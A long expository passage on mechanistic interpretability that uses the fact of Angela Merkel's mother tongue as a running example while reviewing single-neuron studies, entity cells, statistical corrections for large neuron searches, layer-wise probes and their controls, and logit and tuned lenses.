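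The researchers then used the network's 4,096 units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier that used all the units was right 92.88% of the time, and a simple threshold on a single unit was right 92.30% of the time. This shows that the other 4,095 units add little once this one is known. Radford and colleagues took the result to suggest that the unit holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment, but the other units might contain a second copy of the information. The researchers could have tested this by training a classifier on all the units except this one.

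Besides recording the unit's value, the researchers fixed it while the model wrote new reviews, which showed that the unit influenced the text as well as reflecting it. The model wrote favourable reviews when the value was positive and unfavourable ones when it was negative, though some of the unfavourable reviews contained favourable sentences.

Sentiment is an unusually easy case because most reviews express it and it affects the choice of many later words. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features were the ones that got their own neurons. A feature for one politician would matter much less to a model's predictions, so the sentiment unit is weak evidence for a Merkel neuron.

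### Labelling the neurons of a transformer

Geva and colleagues applied the recording method to the MLP neurons of a transformer, sampling 10 neurons from each of its 16 layers. They computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

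The researchers found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most were shallow, such as a shared last word. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the patterns were more often semantic. A neuron in layer 16 responded to sentences about television shows that had no particular word in common. They confirmed the difference by deleting the last word of a prefix, which reduced activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

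These numbers are less impressive than they may seem, because only one student labelled each neuron and the study didn't have students look for patterns in 25 randomly chosen prefixes as a comparison. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also suggests that many neurons were polysemantic, unless some patterns were variants of one another.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with a concept and looked for neurons that respond to it, using a method called sparse probing. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a small number of neurons, k. If a probe with k = 1 predicts a property almost as well as one with k = 100, a single neuron carries most of the information about it that the larger group does. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is more spread out. The case studies included factual properties from Wikidata and neurons that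 respond to the general context of a passage. However, such a probe finds neurons for a category. A probe trained to predict which people speak German might select a neuron that responds to anything German, which would not locate the fact that Merkel speaks German.

Labelling by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested those descriptions in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The label "Angela Merkel" would fail if the neuron stayed inactive on some passages about her, or if it also responded to Helmut Kohl. The second, causal test checked whether intervening on the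 neuron changed how the model handled the concept.

Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations makes errors likely, because it leaves out passages that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, as well as the neuron's weaker responses to other things. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language is precise enough for such explanations and whether single neurons are the right unit to explain.

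Interest in single neurons has nevertheless revived. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* states its conclusion in its title, and Cammarata's 2026 audit found that most of the neuron poles he examined had one main function. The two checks that Huang and colleagues applied are still necessary, because a readable label is only a hypothesis about when a neuron is active and what it does.

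### Selective neurons that hardly matter

It is tempting to assume that the most selective neurons are also the most important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption in image classifiers. They measured each unit's selectivity for a class of images as:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only for dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

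The researchers then set units to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also showed no sign that selective units mattered more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading. They added that the result might not extend to selectivity for simpler features, because they had measured selectivity only for whole classes.

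These experiments measured the average damage over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test class by class in a network that recognizes 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one class in 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

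Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding when they measured the average damage across classes. When they measured damage to the worst-affected class instead, selective units did matter more. Taking the worst of 365 classes tends to give large numbers, since some class may drop by chance. But they also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most hurt a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered accuracy on that class by over 40 points on average, while removing ten random units had a negligible effect.

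Bau and colleagues guarded against chance more carefully in 2020 by ranking units on one set of images and measuring the effect of removing them on another. Their scene network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer reduced this to 64.0%, and removing 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept only those 20 units in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The 20 units were therefore close to necessary and sufficient for this task, and fairly specific to it.

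The researchers found these units by removing them. Recording their activity afterwards helped explain the result, since the top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. For the Merkel fact, this means that a test on general text would probably miss the effect of removing a Merkel neuron. A researcher would have to remove the candidate neuron, then ask the model about Merkel and about other people.

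### Chance hits in a large search

A neuron can also look selective by chance. Suppose a researcher records the MLP neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 28 layers of 18,944 such neurons each, or about 530,000 in total. The researcher uses 50 passages about Merkel and 50 about other politicians, and tests whether each neuron's average activation differs between the two groups. A neuron with no connection to Merkel has a one in a thousand chance of getting a p-value of 0.001 or lower, so about 530 neurons will pass at that level even if none of them has anything to do with her.

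One remedy is to test the 530 candidates again on new passages. If all of them were chance hits, fewer than one on average would pass again. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false hit below 5%, a neuron would need a p-value below about 0.0000001 to count as a hit.

A third approach directly estimates the highest score that chance alone would produce. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used it in *ConceptTracer* to study TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, running on emergency-department records. They scored how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with each of several hundred diagnoses, and how much of the neuron's total association belonged to that diagnosis alone. Then they shuffled the diagnoses among the patients many times, recalculating all the scores and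 recording the highest each time. A real score counted only if it exceeded nearly all of those highest scores.

Fewer than 1% of neurons passed the test for any diagnosis. These neurons were entries in each layer's output vectors, so they may be less natural units than the hidden neurons of an MLP block. Sparse probes found only some of the strongest pairs of neuron and diagnosis, and missed the most selective ones. Knauer and colleagues concluded that finding the best pairs requires searching all of them.

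Correlated neurons cause a further difficulty. If two neurons carry the same information about Merkel, neither adds anything to the other, and a test of what each contributes beyond the rest of the layer may reject both. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) deals with this by testing groups before individuals. The method works on one layer at a time:

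1. On data reserved for this purpose, arrange the neurons in a tree, so that neurons with strongly correlated activations share a branch. The root is the whole layer, and each leaf is one neuron.
2. On new data, test whether the whole layer carries information about the property of interest.
3. If it does, test each of the two branches for information that the rest of the layer lacks.
4. Continue down every branch that passes, and stop wherever a test fails.

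A group C passes if its parent passed and

p × M / |C| ≤ α

where M is the number of neurons in the layer, |C| the number in the group, and α the permitted chance of any false finding in the layer. In a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, with α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value below 0.05, a group of 100 neurons one below about 0.00026, and a single neuron one below 0.0000026. A search through all 28 layers has to divide α among them. The threshold for a single neuron is then the same as with the Bonferroni correction, so the method does not make individual neurons easier to find. Its advantage is that it can report a small group when the data cannot separate the group's members.

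In simulations with 32 artificial units, the method's rate of false findings stayed close to the intended 5%. Choosing the units with the highest average scores included at least one wrong unit in almost every run. When two informative units were near-duplicates, the method found a group within the pair even with little data, but it needed much more data to pick out the individual units. The researchers also applied it to a network that predicts the activity of zebrafish DNA in 12 cell types, where it selected 112 of 352 units. Many of these units' patterns matched known binding sites for regulatory proteins.

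The researchers have tried the method only on DNA models. A language model would be harder, because the test must predict each neuron's activation from the thousands of others in its layer, and the error guarantee depends on the accuracy of those predictions. When the method runs on activations, the guarantee covers only the claim that a group of neurons carries information, not that the network uses it.

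### Entity cells

The closest thing to a Merkel neuron so far comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). They searched seven language models for what they call entity cells, MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing and help the model recall facts about it. Their list of 200 popular entities included 48 people, such as Barack Obama and Queen Victoria, but not Merkel.

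For each entity, the researchers wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They first converted each activation a into a standardized value z, using the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 general prompts. Then they scored how high and how steady z was across the prompts about the entity (the full formulas also add a tiny constant to each denominator):

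z = (a − μ) / σ

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with z-values of 6 and 8 has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, so S = 49. One with values of 2 and 12 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, so S = 9.8. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model became the candidate.

The score has two weaknesses. First, Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and some of the 530,000 neurons will have almost identical values on both prompts by chance. The standard deviation of those values is then close to zero, which makes S very large. Second, the score does not compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that responds to every famous name could get the highest score. Most of the 200 entities had different top neurons, but a few shared one, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of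 Troy. Both names in each of these pairs end in the same word, which suggests that some of these neurons respond partly to the last word of the name.

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. The search covered all 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, but 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. These neurons responded to different forms of a name, not just to one sequence of tokens. One neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts.

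To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers multiplied each one's activation by a negative number, down to −3. When they multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3, a normalized score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial loss for the entity itself without the model breaking down generally. For places, 56 of 82 passed, and for people, 26 of 48 did. Multiplying by −3 is harsher than setting the activation to zero, because it makes the neuron subtract a multiple of its value vector from the residual stream. Recall might have fallen less if the activation had been set to zero.

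The next experiment tested whether setting a single neuron could take the place of an entity's name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal state at X to an average over many entities. Then they set one neuron to the value it takes for a particular entity, such as Obama, or to an exaggerated version of that value. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. There were 262 questions about the entities with trusted neurons, and the model answered 109 of them correctly when it saw the real name. Setting the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for a different entity's neuron.

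The contrast with the two controls is large, but 63.3% is probably an overestimate. For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from its average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that a single fixed strength might give a lower figure. The higher strengths also push the neuron far outside its usual range, so success shows more about what the neuron's output can do to the model than about what it does on an ordinary prompt.

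Other models gave weaker results. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the first test, but the two models share most of their training. In Qwen3-8B the top neurons were again mostly in early layers, with less consistent effects. In the four models from other developers, the top neurons were more spread out and often deeper, and far fewer passed:

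| Model | Passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the last four models, changing the form of a name left the top neuron the same in only 30% to 50% of cases. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data could explain the gap. Their choice of entities probably helped too, because they started with countries, cities and very famous people, and less popular entities were less likely to have a usable neuron.

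### Storing facts or giving access to them

Even if a model had a neuron for Merkel that passed both tests, that neuron would not necessarily store the fact that her mother tongue is German. At the position of her name, the neuron adds a multiple of the same value vector whatever the prompt goes on to ask, so later components must use the question to choose between "German", "Hamburg" and "chancellor".

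The vector might only identify Merkel, while MLP blocks in later layers supply the facts about her. Yona and colleagues favour this reading and describe the cells as access points to facts stored elsewhere. Alternatively, the vector could contain several facts, each along its own direction, and attention heads could copy the relevant one to the end of the prompt. In either case, suppressing the neuron would remove all the facts, and activating it would restore them.

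To help separate the two readings, a researcher could activate the neuron as before but switch off the later MLP blocks at the position of the name. If the model still answered "German", those blocks would not be needed to supply the fact. If it no longer did, the first reading would gain support, although switching off so many blocks might disrupt the model in other ways.

Elhelo and colleagues found that different question formats depend on different components. Access could still run through one neuron, because their search required components to be specific to one format and would have missed a neuron that identifies Merkel in all of them.

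The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct or delete a fact. Suppressing a Merkel neuron would damage the model's answers about her birthplace and career as well as her language, so it is a poor way to correct one error. It might not delete the fact either. Yona and colleagues varied the spelling and language of names, but a prompt can also identify a person by a description such as "the woman who was chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2021". If the model can get from that description to "German" without using the neuron, the fact is still in its weights.

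## Reading information out of each layer

A search for individual neurons can miss information that a layer spreads over many of them, but a probe trained on the whole layer can still find it. For example, to see where in a model a person's mother tongue becomes readable, researchers would record every layer's activations on several hundred people's names, train a separate probe for each layer, and plot the probes' accuracy on new names against depth.

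### One classifier per layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced this method for image classifiers. They froze a trained network so that the probes could not alter it, then fitted one linear classifier to each layer:

prediction = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the layer's vector of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights and constants, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Differences in probe results between layers therefore reflect the activations more than luck in training.

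In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 88% after the third block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. By the data-processing inequality, later layers cannot have added information about the class, so they must have put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

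The steady improvement comes partly from the choice of labels, since training rewards the network for making these same classes linearly separable at the end. The architecture also helps. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network for handwritten digits reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A researcher therefore has to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the model before crediting training with making a property readable.

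While the class becomes easier to read, other details of the input become harder to recover. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this loss in nine image networks. For each convolutional layer, they sampled small patches of the layer's own input and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. They scored the reconstructions on new images:

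R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the first scored close to 1.0 and the last only 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of the nine networks, including ResNet-50.

The ratio of input directions to output channels predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions needed to describe 98% of the variation in a layer's input, and divided by the number of channels in its output. The higher this ratio, the less they could recover, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91 across the networks. Layers with a ratio below 1 kept almost everything at any depth. In ResNet-50, four neighbouring layers with identical dimensions scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

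These scores compare each layer only with its immediate input, so they do not measure how much of the original photograph remains. A larger decoder can often recover more information. In a network such as ResNet-50, information that a convolution loses may still reach later layers through a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output.

### The order of linguistic properties in BERT

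Language models are not trained to label parts of speech, so these labels need not become easier to read with depth. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied at which layers such properties become readable in BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in missing words. They used eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing).

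A separate probe for each layer would not show when BERT resolves a property, because the relevant information may be spread over several layers and a later layer may discard some of it. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained cumulative probes. The probe for layer ℓ reads a weighted mixture of that layer and all earlier ones, so its score normally rises as ℓ increases. Writing Δ(ℓ) for the gain from adding layer ℓ, they calculated:

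expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Both sums start at layer 1, so they leave out whatever the probe can predict from the token vectors without context. Suppose a score rises from 80 at layer 0 to 86, 90 and 92 with layers 1, 2 and 3, then stays there. The gains are 6, 4 and 2, and the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 12, or about 1.7.

A second measure used the weights that the probe with access to all layers had learned to give each layer. The average layer number, weighted this way, shows which depth the probe relied on most.

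On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language-processing software carried out these steps in roughly the same order. Information about meaning was spread more widely across layers than information about syntax, which was concentrated in a few. The 24-layer and 12-layer versions of BERT gave the same general order, at similar depths relative to their number of layers.

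The two measures gave different depths. In the larger model, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the probe gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can classify correctly from shallow statistics. The expected layer therefore depends on how many easy examples a test contains, as well as on what BERT does. If a test of mother tongues consisted mostly of people like Merkel, whose names suggest the right language, the expected layer would be low even if the model needed many layers for everyone else.

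Individual sentences also departed from the average order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In a later layer, after identifying it as the thing being smoked, they relabelled it as an organization, meaning the team.

Later studies weakened the claim that each property has its own layer. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but the layer weights had several peaks and valleys, so no single layer contained all the useful information for a task. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the original probes and found the evidence for a separation by layer inconclusive. Its own probe also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, and found stronger regularities in these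 factors than in depth alone.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can score well by memorizing its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the random labels have nothing to do with grammar, they reasoned that the probe could only learn them by memorizing which word had which label. They then calculated:

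selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

(This is unrelated to the selectivity of a single unit for a class of images.) Suppose a researcher has ten sentences about each of 300 people, trains probes on eight of them and tests on the other two. In the control task, each person gets a random language. The results might be:

| Probe | Real languages | Random languages | Selectivity |
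|---|---|---|---|
| With a hidden layer | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Linear | 92% | 40% | 52 points |

The linear probe is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence that the activations carry information about mother tongues. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern for parts of speech. Their linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, but more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe has used spurious features.

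The control works only if the same people appear in training and testing. If the test names are new, no probe can predict their random languages, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The control also doesn't detect shortcuts other than memorizing names. A probe that associates surname endings with languages could do well on the real task and badly on the control, and so look highly selective.

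Researchers can design a control for the shortcut they suspect, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning can recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. A control like the first one for the Merkel probe would assign a random language to each surname ending.

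Random labels are also an imperfect baseline. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task is unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In a control task, each word always has the same label, so the best a probe can do is memorize those labels and guess the most frequent label for words it has not seen.

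*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control gave a misleading result. Its method trains a prompt that makes the language model itself produce the label, instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations may contain information that helps with the control task, contrary to what Hewitt and Liang assumed. For example, if a layer clearly represents which word it is processing, a probe needs little capacity of its own to learn an arbitrary label for each word.

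### Counting the cost of reading

Accuracy also doesn't show how much training a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The more easily a probe can predict the labels from the activations, the shorter the message.

One version of their method sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any help, at log₂K bits per label for K equally likely labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

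total bits = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. Suppose the labels are the mother tongues of 300 people, with eight equally common languages. Without activations, each label costs three bits, or 900 in total. The table shows what two layers might cost:

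| Block | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 people | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Next 80 | 120 bits | 200 bits |
| Last 200 | 100 bits | 200 bits |
| Total | 280 bits | 460 bits |

With enough training data, probes on both layers might reach the same accuracy, but the probe on layer A needs fewer examples. If the languages were random and every person appeared only once, the probe would not shorten the description of the labels. Voita and Titov's other version also counts the description of the probe's weights, so memorizing examples makes the total longer. They tested their approach on a type of probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and report that the approach did not need the tuning that control tasks require.

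Usable information, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), makes the role of the probe part of the definition. It is the number of bits that activations save when the predictor must come from a fixed family V, such as all linear classifiers:

usable information = (lowest cost without the activations) − (lowest cost with them)

Both quantities are average bits per label, using the best predictor in V. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. In the earlier example, where the property is whether two on-off neurons differ, suppose all four combinations are equally likely. A linear classifier then saves no bits when it reads the two neurons directly, but it can save a full bit after the next layer's ReLU step. Spiridonov and colleagues regard their recoverability score as closer to measures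 like usable information than to mutual information.

Researchers still have to choose V, the set of allowed probes. Pimentel and colleagues favour the most expressive probe available, since a weak one underestimates how much information is present. For localization, a simpler probe may be more relevant. Attention heads and MLP neurons read the residual stream through dot products, so a linear probe roughly indicates what a single later component could extract. A very powerful probe might compute Merkel's mother tongue from the layer 1 representation of her name, long before the model does.

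### Predicting a factual error

Researchers can also train probes to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) did this in *NeuroActiSep* with MLP neurons in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the neurons' activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer. Using 8,000 factual prompts, they ranked neurons by how much an activation-based score differed between correctly and incorrectly answered prompts. They then trained classifiers on the selected neurons using other sets of questions.

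Each classifier's result is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the nonlinear classifiers scored between 0.830 and 0.843.

The classifiers had limited success when the researchers allowed only neurons from the lower layers. Performance improved as the researchers included the middle layers, then levelled off. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, choosing neurons from the first half or three-quarters of the layers worked better than choosing from all of them. The last layers therefore seem to add little to what a classifier can already read from the middle ones.

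The ranking mattered less than these scores suggest. In a test on the original prompts, with as many neurons as there are entries in the residual stream, neurons drawn at random did slightly better than the selected ones:

| Model | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.753 | 0.768 |

Selecting neurons helped more when the sets were small. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, and a linear classifier using just 16 of them beat one using the last layer's whole residual stream. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, selection gave no advantage for Qwen at any size. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry the signal. A small set of neurons that predicts the signal well is therefore not necessarily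 where the model stores it.

Such a classifier might detect that a model is about to give the wrong mother tongue for Merkel, but it would not identify the right one. The researchers did not intervene on the neurons, so the neurons may reflect another cause of the error, such as how rarely a name appears in the training data.

### Readable but not used

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, a researcher can remove the information and see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) does this in three steps:

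1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and find the direction w it relies on.
2. Remove that direction from every activation vector h.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.

If w has length 1, the second step is:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). Now w · h′ is zero, so w no longer distinguishes between activations. The researchers then let BERT continue from the altered activations and measured how much worse it predicted missing words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

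Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT's predictions depended on that property. Their method removes directions from a representation until linear probes can no longer find the property. However, a nonlinear probe may still find it, and the removed directions may also carry related information. For example, removing mother tongue from the representation of Merkel's name could easily remove some information about her nationality.

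The layer where information is easiest to read can differ from the layer where it affects the output. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) found this for demographic information in language models. Sparse autoencoders showed that the information was strongly represented in early layers, but interventions, including ablation and activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), had a measurable effect mostly in later layers.

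Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for the same gap in something a model has to infer. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about research plans. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor, but none stated their credentials. The researchers trained probes to predict the partner's expertise from the model's state just before its next turn. Accuracy peaked at 79% in layer 8 of 80 and was close to chance (25%) by layer 40.

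For pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, they took the difference between the two sets of activations at a layer and added it to one of the runs. A probe in the last layer measured how far the model's state moved towards the other expertise level:

effect = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Here p is the probe's confidence in the source conversation's level, measured in the altered run, the unaltered target run and the source run. An effect of 0 means none of the difference between the source and target runs reached the last layer, and 1 means all of it did. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where expertise was easiest to read, and 0.86 at layer 36.

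This measure partly favours late layers, because a change made close to the final probe has fewer layers to pass through. The probe's results are also doubtful if expertise is barely readable so late in the model. A test without a probe gives better support: changes in late layers altered about one in three of the model's five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 barely affected them. Okamoto and Sarti present the study as an initial demonstration, with one model and a small set of artificial conversations.

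A network can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. Huang and Chang (2025, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*) found this in the middle layers of image transformers that count objects. Changing the vectors at the objects' positions had a strong effect there, though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from those vectors, but changing them had no effect.

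A model may use information even when intervening at one place does not change its output. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* studied how Llama-3.2-3B recognizes a task from a few examples in its prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at some positions, but replacing the activations there never transferred the task to another prompt, in any of the 28 layers. The study concludes that the model distributes the task over several positions.

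An intervention can also be too weak to reveal an effect. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which examines how a language model represents demographic groups, patching one to three attention heads at the end of the prompt changed nothing, but that test could have altered less than 2% of the total prediction error. Patching all 32 heads of layer 11 at the word naming the group had a small effect. It moved predictions about groups defined by age and political party in the right direction in 59% of trials.

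The layer where a probe reads information most accurately is sometimes also among the layers that most influence the output. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language, probe accuracy peaked at layer 5 of a 28-layer model, and patching had its largest effects in layers 0 to 7. However, the measured change in the output fell only from about 6.5 in those layers to 5.4 at layer 22, so the later layers mattered almost as much.

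### Translating activations into words

A probe can only look for properties that the researcher has already labelled. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, instead uses the model's own output matrix to translate a middle layer into words. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

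logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h)

Here h is the residual stream after some layer, LayerNorm is the model's final normalization step, and W_U is the matrix that normally converts the last layer's vector into a score for each token. The lens shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. It needs no training, so it cannot memorize labels.

The table shows what the lens might produce for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in a 32-layer model, read at the position of "is". All the words and numbers are invented for illustration.

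| After layer | Highest-scoring words | Probability of "German" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "not", "the", "also" | less than 0.1% |
| 12 | "spoken", "the", "language" | 0.2% |
| 18 | "language", "English", "German" | 6% |
| 22 | "German", "English", "Germany" | 41% |
| 27 | "German", "Deutsch", "English" | 83% |
| 32 | "German", "English", "Polish" | 78% |

The model could store the fact between layers 18 and 22 or in an earlier layer, and the table would look the same. An MLP block in layer 6 might have added "German" at the position of "Merkel", and an attention head in layer 20 might then have copied it to "is". Alternatively, the head might have copied only Merkel's identity, and an MLP block in layer 21 might have supplied the language. Applying the lens at the position of "Merkel" might help, but the model is predicting the next word there, so other words could dominate the scores.

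An early layer may contain information even when the logit lens gives the corresponding word a low probability. The lens decodes every layer as if it represented words in the same directions as the last one. If layer 12 represents "German" in some other direction, the lens will miss it, even though a later layer might convert it to the direction the last layer uses.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) corrects for such differences by learning a translation for each layer:

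logits = W_U · LayerNorm(A h + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This usually gives more sensible words in early layers, but the translation can learn shortcuts, as a probe can. If German-looking names are usually followed by "German" in the training prompts, the translation might produce that answer before the model has computed it.

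The newer Jacobian lens appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. In a transformer, it can estimate how a direction in a middle layer will affect the model's later state, whereas the logit lens treats the direction as if it passed through the remaining layers unchanged. The estimate may be poor when later layers are strongly nonlinear, because derivatives describe small changes.

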